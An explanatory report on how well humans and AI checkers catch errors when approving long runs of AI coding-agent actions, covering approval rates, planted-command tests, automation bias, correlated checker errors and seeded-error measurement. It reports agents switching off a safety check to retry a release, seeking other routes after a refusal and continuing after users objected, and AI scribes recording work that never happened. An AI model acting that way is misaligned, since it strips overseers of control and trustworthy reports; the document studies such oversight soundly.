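| 8 valve and switch positions | Made specific: the checker goes to each component and writes down the position she finds |
| 2 general questions, such as whether the pump is ready for service | Replaced: before the job, an engineer compares the procedure with what the pump has to be able to do |

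The checker now has 12 items to check after the job, made up of four calculations and eight inspections. At the pace of the therapists who needed 5 to 10 minutes for 16 items, a 40-item list would take about 13 to 25 minutes and a 12-item list about 4 to 8. The calculations and the walk to each component will use up some or all of the time saved. If Kawado's detection rates applied to the calculated settings, a different person would miss about 40 of every 100 errors by reading over the work and about 12 by redoing the calculations from scratch.

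One of the eight inspections covers the position of the pump's control switch. The engineer draws up this part of the list from the pump's design, so it includes the switch even if the procedure's writer forgot the step that returns the switch to automatic. The control room does not count the pump as available until it has the inspection results, so a performer who forgets the last step cannot also cause the check to be missed. A warning light that comes on whenever the switch is on manual would reveal the same omission without relying on anyone's memory.

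The redesign creates some new gaps. The software will accept a pressure that the performer copied from the previous overhaul if it is within limits, so the gauge should send its reading directly to the form. When the two calculations disagree, a third person settles it from the source data, because the checker might change her answer to match. One named operator does all 12 items, and the plant tells her how many errors she found and how many she missed. It can be certain of those counts only if it inserted the errors deliberately.

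## Do people catch errors when they approve long runs of AI actions?

In the redesigned pump check, one person examines 12 items. Someone who supervises an AI coding agent may have to approve or reject hundreds of commands a day, usually without a list of what to look for. Few researchers have measured how many errors these supervisors catch. The largest test comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

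### Where a person can approve

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model reads the task and proposes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes its next call. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. A coding agent told to fix a bug might read a dozen files, edit three of them, run the tests, and edit and test again.

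A person can approve the plan, each action or the finished result:

| Approval step | What the person sees | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps, before the agent acts | Errors in carrying out the plan |
| Each action | One command or edit, before it takes effect | Steps the agent never proposes, and the combined effect of several actions |
| Result | The finished code, document or booking | Side effects that leave no trace in the result |

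According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files, but could read and search files without asking.

When an agent omits a step, the user gets no approval request for it. If an agent should back up a database before changing it and doesn't, the user sees only the request to change the database. She has to remember that a backup should come first, just as a checker without a list has to remember the pump's control switch.

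A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose a user has forbidden an agent to share customer records outside the company. The agent copies the records into a project folder and later publishes the folder. Each request may look acceptable when it arrives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this argument and adds that, even with a full log, reviewers will find the problem only if they are willing to piece the sequence together.

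Reviewing only the finished code may not reveal what else the agent did along the way, such as deleting a file elsewhere. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore treats checking the code and checking the actions as separate tasks. It notes that little is known about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully also look closely at its actions.

All of these are primed checks, and the person may see little besides the agent's answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can do a great deal. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script authorises whatever code the script contains.

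### How long agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that the median turn in Claude Code, from the user's message until the agent stops, lasted only about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were growing quickly. One turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and longer than 45 minutes by January 2026.

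Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a developer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning. A person would have to stay up all night to approve each action in such a run, so they have to rely on automatic approval and review the result.

### What approval rates can show

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode. Its August 2026 post puts the figure at 97%. Neither is a detection rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user refuses 70:

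| Which requests the user refuses | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harmful ones and 60 others | 10 | 60 | 100% |
| 70 chosen at random | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 7% |
| Only harmless ones | 0 | 70 | 0% |

If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who approves 97% of the requests refuses 30, which could include all 10 harmful ones. A higher approval rate therefore doesn't show that people have become less careful.

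Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and don't necessarily mean growing trust.

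Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may reject some sound plans because they prefer a different approach.

Users' settings give firmer evidence that many actions get no check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

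People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in the February study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

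The increase in interruptions may mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Part of it may also be objections they would otherwise have made by refusing a permission request, since someone who has switched off those requests can object only by interrupting. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many errors people let pass.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make the command's effect clear. Like hospital incident reports, these reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

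Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most requests for a person's permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Tests with known errors

To support that change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

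The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or about 14%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests.

That decline fits the prevalence effect, since nearly every earlier request had been harmless. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly.

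The overall figure may also understate how often people catch errors in real work. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check did better than people. An independent test on developers' own projects would be more convincing, but only a very large flaw in the design could explain a measured detection rate of 13.6% if the true rate were high.

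If people caught errors at that rate in long runs, their approval would add little protection. In the earlier 200-step example, it would lower the share of runs that end with an uncaught error from 45% to about 41%.

In the published counts, people and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. The automated check blocked 937 of the commands people reviewed and allowed 116. People caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%). If the two checks had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding people's refusals to the automated check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The overlap probably arose because some commands were hard for both to recognise, as in the earlier calculation of two checkers who never communicate.

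#### Approving plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval and action approval separately. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent to complete six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or change each action, and some could do both. The rest had to accept whatever the agent did. The table gives the share of people who ended with a correct result in three of the tasks and on average.

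| Task | No involvement | Approve each action | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions, of which the agent would omit one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| A trip for which the agent often picked the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarms, with a correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent could perform only one action for each main step of its plan, but the plan put both transactions under the same step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could prevent this by splitting the step in two, but few did. Those who could only approve actions had no way to add the missing one. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan said they trusted it.

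The flaw was hard to see because the plan mentioned both transactions. A reader would notice it only if she remembered the one-action rule from the tutorial. The result therefore shows that a plan can look complete to someone who doesn't know how the agent will carry it out, but not how often people notice that a step is missing from the text of a plan.

The trip task was a fairer test of whether people compare an action with their instructions. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people approved each action, the share who ended with the correct result rose, but only to 22% or 23%.

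Participants also introduced errors into plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. The Department of Energy requires checkers to report discrepancies but change nothing, which guards against the same danger. Taking part also increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

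The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026, and participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Newer agents would probably make fewer of these errors, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

#### Errors that announce themselves

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how the visibility of an error affects whether people notice it. Each of 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the available checks missed, and sometimes visibly failed those checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did on screen and how confident they felt.

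Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Others had evidence of the defect on their screens but misread it. Differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result, because the same people worked under all three conditions.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they looked closely only when something went wrong. One had trusted an AI system until it cited an article that didn't exist. Users who check the work only after a visible failure will catch few of the errors that don't cause one.

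Automated tests can add to this problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers use test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct, partly because the code is hard to review. A passing test is good evidence only about what it tests, so if the agent leaves out a safeguard that no test covers, every test can still pass.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which human collaboration improved an agent's performance. A user can help a great deal by explaining preferences or supplying facts that the agent lacks, but neither requires noticing an error the agent has already made.

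### Reviewing code written by AI

Software teams usually ask a colleague to review a set of code changes, called a pull request, before merging it into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The analysis covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written with AI.

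| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the share with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number of changes without human review grew about ninefold.

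The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment, like a signature on a checklist, doesn't show how carefully the reviewer looked.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (a revert) declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because reverts should have risen if the extra code had immediately caused serious problems in the product.

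Steady merge and revert rates don't show that reviewers still catch the same share of errors. The merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers let more errors through. A defect raises the revert rate only if someone notices it and undoes the whole change. Security weaknesses may stay hidden for months, and developers can repair a fault without reverting anything.

Even a perfect count of the defects that got past review would not show what share reviewers caught, because the count also depends on how many defects there were to catch. Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect, reviewers miss 30% of those, and developers merge every change after correcting the defects found. Then 3% of merged changes are defective. If AI halved the share of defective changes to 5% and reviewers missed 60% of those, the result would again be 3%. The count also rises with the amount of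 code, since three times as many changes at the same defect rate put three times as many defects in the product.

One result suggests that reviewers did check AI-written work before approving it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. But by then most changes carried the label, so the few without it may have been unusual.

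### Automation bias

Psychologists studied the same problem in cockpits long before coding agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. Students with the aid responded to far fewer of the events it failed to report than students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

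*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* also reports that when the aid worked correctly, participants who used it responded with 88.67% accuracy, compared with 83.68% for those without it. An aid can therefore improve performance overall while making people worse at noticing its failures. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether a second person would help. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not report, and as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Crews would have done much better if their two members had missed events independently. They probably failed together because both relied on the same aid.

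Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but they still missed events that the aid did not report. An unreported event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to question. If this carries over to AI agents, a warning to be careful may help a user question a bad command without helping her notice a missing backup. This is an inference, since the participants were students flying a simulator with an aid far simpler than an AI agent.

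### What carries over from human procedures

Several findings about people checking people probably apply to agents too, but the direct evidence for them is uneven:

| Finding from human procedures | Evidence with automated systems or AI agents |
|---|---|
| People catch more errors that have a visible sign | The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment found this with a coding agent |
| People miss steps that were left out | The currency task points the same way, but no one compared planted omissions with planted wrong actions |
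| People catch less when errors are rare | Detection fell after many harmless requests, though nobody varied how common the harmful ones were |
| Two people can share a blind spot | Cockpit crews shared one with each other, but the experiments with agents tested people one at a time |

Approving AI actions also has features with no close equivalent in a hospital or a plant. The first is the volume of requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a user sees 100 requests a day. She will see a harmful one about every ten working days. If she catches 13.6% of them, she will catch one about every 74 working days, so she will get little practice and have good reason to think the agent is safe.

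A second operator can usually check a valve faster than the first could service it, but an AI agent can write code faster than a person can read it. The person must therefore either slow the agent down or examine less of its work. The software company mostly chose to examine less and used automated review to cover the rest.

An AI agent can also give a fluent explanation for each plan or action. The second operator at a plant may be persuaded by a colleague, but doesn't normally read a written case for each valve setting. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clearly organised and covered most of the task. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. They also cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which convincing explanations led people to rely on a language model when it was wrong.

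An agent's errors may be unfamiliar to the user. Nurses learn the common ways a dose can be wrong, but an agent may carry out a well-formed command that solves the wrong problem or goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job", after which the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. When a safety check failed during a software release, another agent tried again with the check switched off. Such commands may look correct as written, so the user has to compare them with what she asked for and what she knows about the system.

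Someone who approves an AI agent's actions usually gave the instruction herself and knows what she meant by it, which gives her an advantage over a second nurse checking a colleague's work. She may also find it easier to refuse an agent than a first officer does to challenge a captain, although no one seems to have tested this.

But refusing an action may not be enough to stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so the user may soon face a different request with the same purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents, including 42 in which a person recognised a problem but could not regain control. In 25 of them, the agent continued or made matters worse after the user objected. In the other 17, it carried on after the user tried to intervene or interrupt it.

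## How should approval of long AI runs be arranged and tested?

Approving every action in a long run takes a lot of time and cannot reveal a step that the agent never proposed. A reviewer would probably catch more errors by checking the plan, stopping the agent before the few irreversible actions, and inspecting the results. No study appears to have compared that combination with approving each action, so part of the case for it is inferred from hospitals and nuclear plants.

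### One run of 300 actions

Suppose a small company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent takes 300 actions that would normally need permission. Most edit files or run tests, but six are irreversible, such as deleting the old database. Reading all 300 at 20 seconds each would take a person 100 minutes.

Five things go wrong. The agent never copies the documents attached to the records, because the plan has no step for them. It pauses the nightly backup and does not restart it. It lets all staff read the new records instead of only the sales team. It deletes a folder that another program needs. It also sends some real records to an outside website to test their format.

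In the table, "yes" means the person has the necessary information in front of her, though she may still overlook it. The times assume 15 seconds for each of the plan's 20 steps, two minutes for each irreversible action, and one minute for each of 15 end states.

| Error | Approve every action | Approve the plan | Stop before irreversible actions | Inspect the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents never copied | No | Yes, if she thinks of them | Perhaps, when the agent asks to delete the old database | Yes, if they are on her list |
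| Backup left off | Only the pause | Only if the plan includes the pause | No | Yes, if it is on her list |
| Access too wide | Yes | Only if the plan specifies access | No | Yes |
| Wrong folder deleted | Yes, in time | Unlikely | Yes, in time | Yes, too late |
| Records sent outside | Yes, in time | Unlikely | Yes, in time | No |
| Time needed | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

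The last three arrangements together take 32 minutes and give the person a chance to catch all five errors, but only if whoever wrote the list of end states thought to include the documents and the backup.

Approving each action lets a person refuse a bad command before it does harm. But the professional testers of Claude Code refused only about 14% of dangerous commands, and many users don't approve each action for long. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of the practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, and those interviewed tended to supervise the agent less as their confidence in it grew.

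The evidence on plans, which also comes from people working with agents, is discouraging. Few participants fixed the flawed currency plan, and some introduced errors into correct plans. They might introduce fewer errors if they could only send a plan back with an objection, much as nuclear checkers report a discrepancy without correcting it, but this is an inference from human procedures.

The support for stopping only before irreversible actions is mostly design advice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, and leaving low-risk steps to a log and a later check. The argument for fewer, more careful checks in hospitals gives a reason to expect better detection, since each dangerous action gets six times as much attention as it would in a 20-second reading and the person sees far fewer harmless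 requests. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions count as irreversible. If the agent decides during the run and misjudges an action as reversible, it will take that action without a check.

A few extra stops can also limit the damage from an early error. If an error is equally likely at any point in the 300 actions and the person catches it at the next check, the agent would take about 150 further actions on average with a single check at the end, and about 25 with a check every 50 actions. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Neither the arithmetic nor the time saved shows that people catch a larger share of the errors.

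Inspecting the end state is the best of the four arrangements for finding omissions, because it can reveal a missing step even if the agent never proposed it. The evidence comes from checking valves and patients' armbands, so its benefit with agents is also an inference.

### The agent's summary and a separate readout

An agent usually finishes by writing a summary of what it did. A person who reads the summary before inspecting the work is doing a primed check. The summary also comes from the same model that did the work, so if the model had no step for handling the attached documents, the summary probably won't mention them either.

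A machine-written record can also describe work that never happened. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three commercial AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. In an audit of 565 notes from the three products, 31.3% had at least one verified failure.

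A separate readout avoids relying on the agent's account. Before the run, an ordinary program records the state of the company's files, accounts and settings. It does the same afterwards and lists the differences. For the database run, the list would include these lines:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | On | Off |
| People who can read customer records | 4 | 60 |
| Shared templates folder | Present | Absent |

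The backup line shows how a readout can reveal an omission, since the setting differs because the agent skipped the step that would have restored it. But the documents the agent never copied produce no line, because nothing happened to them. To find that omission, the person needs a list of required results, such as "every customer's documents open from the new record". She should write the list before the run and base it on the purpose of the job, not on the agent's plan.

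Sending records to a website may change nothing inside the company, so comparing its systems before and after the run could miss it. The company also needs a log of outgoing connections that the agent can't edit. If the comparison lists several thousand changed files, the list needs sorting before anyone can use it. Software can check the files against the expected changes and show a person the exceptions.

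The person should look at the readout before the summary, although the evidence for this order is modest because hiding a colleague's earlier answers gave mixed results in the experiments on people. The stronger reason to have a readout is that it contains facts the summary may lack.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI model can read 300 actions without getting tired. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers reviewed. How much a second model adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

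In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two large public datasets, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Dataset | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
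|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Suppose a checking model works out each answer itself and approves the performer's answer when the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the performer gets wrong, it will approve 30% of the performer's errors at the Helm rate of agreement, compared with about 17% if the two models' wrong answers matched only by chance.

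Using a checker from a different company helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the first dataset and 2 in the second. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Replacing both performer and checker with better models may therefore reduce errors overall, but the two models could have a larger proportion of the remaining errors in common.

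These are quiz questions, and two models can choose the same wrong answer for reasons that have no parallel in a database move. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to a real check, because they had models judge other models' written answers. They first measured how similar two models' mistakes were. The basic measure compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

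similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

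Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of answers from a Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

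The model that did the work is probably the worst choice of checker. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

A fixed checker can also become less effective as the performer improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a stronger model's errors are subtler and harder for the same checker to catch, even when the model and checker share no weaknesses. An organisation that upgrades its agent should therefore retest its checker.

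Running an AI checker several times doesn't catch the errors it accepts every time. If a checker always accepts 10% of the agent's errors and has a 20% chance of accepting each of the others, one pass lets through 28% of errors. If passes were independent, 2.2% of errors would get through all three of three passes, but here 10.7% do, and more passes can't bring the figure below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a general theory that covers repeated runs of one model and different models with the same blind spots. It recommends measuring a checker on errors that the agent itself has made. A checker may do well on invented errors and still accept the ones this agent tends to make.

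#### Finding what is missing

Models have been much better at noticing something extra than something missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and code changes from which about a tenth of the lines had been removed. Each model received the original and shortened versions together and had to name the missing lines. The F1 score falls when a model misses a deleted line or names a line that is still there.

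The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. They attribute the difference to the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text and has nothing to link to in a gap. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores substantially. When both versions exist, an ordinary file-comparison program is a better choice than a language model because it would find every missing line.

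All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists 14 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Missing steps in an agent's run are harder to catch, because there is no complete version to compare the run with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected wrong items planted in an answer list six to seven times as often as missing items. Models were also worse at writing a complete list than at judging whether a given item belonged on it.

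Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap between judging and listing, but only in some cases. When a simple rule defined the list, reasoning removed nearly all of the gap for GPT-5.1. When models had to write tests for a program from a description, reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1. Listing what a database move requires seems closer to the second task, so a person should be cautious about letting an AI checker write that list alone.

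Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on medical notes. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then asked the checkers to score each flawed note and its correct version. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of a general checker scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

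Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best general scoring checker | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

This is the same remedy as the specific checklist items for nurses, and it still left most omissions undetected. The general checkers had no reasoning budget, so part of the gain from the single prompt may come from extra reasoning. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, so an independent repetition would be useful. The method also benefits here from a consultation transcript that contains the facts that belong in the note. It would lack this advantage with an agent, because the transcript of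 an agent's run contains only what the agent did.

#### Giving the second AI's findings to a person

An AI checker can also pass its findings to a person, who then decides. It is unclear whether people need this help more for omissions than for other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), however, omissions were the hardest type of error for both people and six AI models to find in written reasoning. The tasks differ too much to say which result would hold for agents' runs.

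Suppose a person alone catches 30% of omissions and an AI checker flags 37%. If they miss omissions independently and the person accepts every correct flag, together they catch about 56%. If the person relies on the flags and finds only 10% on her own, the total falls to about 43%. That is still more than either catches alone, but it would be lower if both tended to miss the same omissions.

False alarms make a checker less useful when errors are rare. If the single-prompt checker in the table reviews 1,000 notes and 100 have an omission, it flags about 37 of those and 56 complete notes, so about two in five of its flags are right. If only 10 have an omission, it flags about 4 of those and 61 complete notes. A person may soon start to dismiss the flags when about 15 of every 16 are wrong.

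Few studies have tested such help on agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three user studies in which people verified what a computer-use agent had done. The last study tested whether a new display of the agent's actions helped people find errors. The studies found that agents build assumptions into their work and that people's idea of a correct result can change while they check. A better display may not remove these obstacles.

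AI reviewers can't yet simply replace the person either. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models reviewed 100 sets of code changes, and none found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That figure leaves out any defects the models found that people had missed, and stronger models have appeared since.

A direct trial would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, to see the AI's flags from the start, or to see them only after recording their own findings. The third group's initial findings would be an independent check. Comparing them with the second group's findings would show how much the flags reduce people's own searching.

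### Measuring how many errors the checks catch

Any of these arrangements needs a test with known errors. Airports have run one for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the screener gets a message after each inserted item she catches or misses, and a different one if she raises an alarm when the software has inserted nothing. She gets feedback that real work almost never provides, and she sees threats more often than she otherwise would.

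Seeded errors should resemble the ones the agent actually makes. A company can collect errors from past runs and place them in a copy of its systems, or show a harmful command that never runs, as Anthropic did with its testers. To seed an omission, it can remove a step from a finished run in the copy and leave the system as it would be if the agent had skipped that step, for example with the backup off. Someone must keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them all afterwards so that the test leaves none behind.

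Seeded errors that look artificial can make a check appear better than it is. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked airport screeners to rate a sample of X-ray images with artificially inserted threats. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws, an unrealistic scenario or both. Suppose the same share of seeded errors is unrealistic, and checkers catch 90% of those and 60% of the realistic ones. The measured catch rate would be 70%, 10 percentage points above the rate for realistic errors.

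Frequent seeds cause a similar problem. If one request in 1,000 contains a real error and the company adds a seed to one in 50, the checker meets errors 21 times as often as before. Because of the prevalence effect, she will probably catch a larger share of errors than she would without seeds. That improves safety while the seeding continues, but the measured rate won't apply once the seeding stops.

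#### How many seeds

If a checker catches 28 of 40 seeded errors, her measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points on either side would require about 320 seeded errors.

The total can also hide a large difference between types of error. The 28 might consist of 18 out of 20 wrong actions (90%) and 10 out of 20 omissions (50%). With only 20 seeds of each type, the intervals run from about 70% to 97% and from about 30% to 70%. A company that cares about omissions needs to seed enough of them to measure their detection rate separately.

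A checker who catches all 60 of 60 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, because a checker with that rate would get a perfect score about once in 20 tests. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 seeded errors without a miss. These calculations treat each seeded error as an independent trial, so 60 in one run, checked by one tired person, give less information than 60 spread over many runs and people.

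#### Estimating errors nobody planted

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate the number of real errors. Two reviewers examine the same run without seeing each other's findings. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 10 are half of the total, there are about 20:

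12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four of an estimated 20 remain. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If four errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and if eight had, it would be 15. Someone must also remove false alarms from both lists before making the estimate.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. Shared blind spots break that assumption. Suppose the run has 30 errors, and neither reviewer can recognise 10 of them. The reviewers could still list 12 and 10 errors, with 6 on both lists, and the estimate would be 20. Fourteen errors would then remain, instead of the estimated four.

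Differences in how hard errors are to find have the same effect, even if both reviewers have some chance of catching any given error. In the earlier example, each checker missed 5% of 500 easy errors and 60% of 500 hard ones. Each would find 675 errors, and about 531 would be on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of about 858 errors, which would leave about 39 unfound, but the real number is 181.

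The result is therefore best read as a minimum when reviewers have similar training or use the same AI assistant. Two AI reviewers could give an especially low estimate because models make many of the same errors. If the two reviewers divide the work, the estimate tends to be too high because fewer errors appear on both lists. Seeded errors can help expose a blind spot if whoever designs them doesn't share it.

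### The EU's two-person rule

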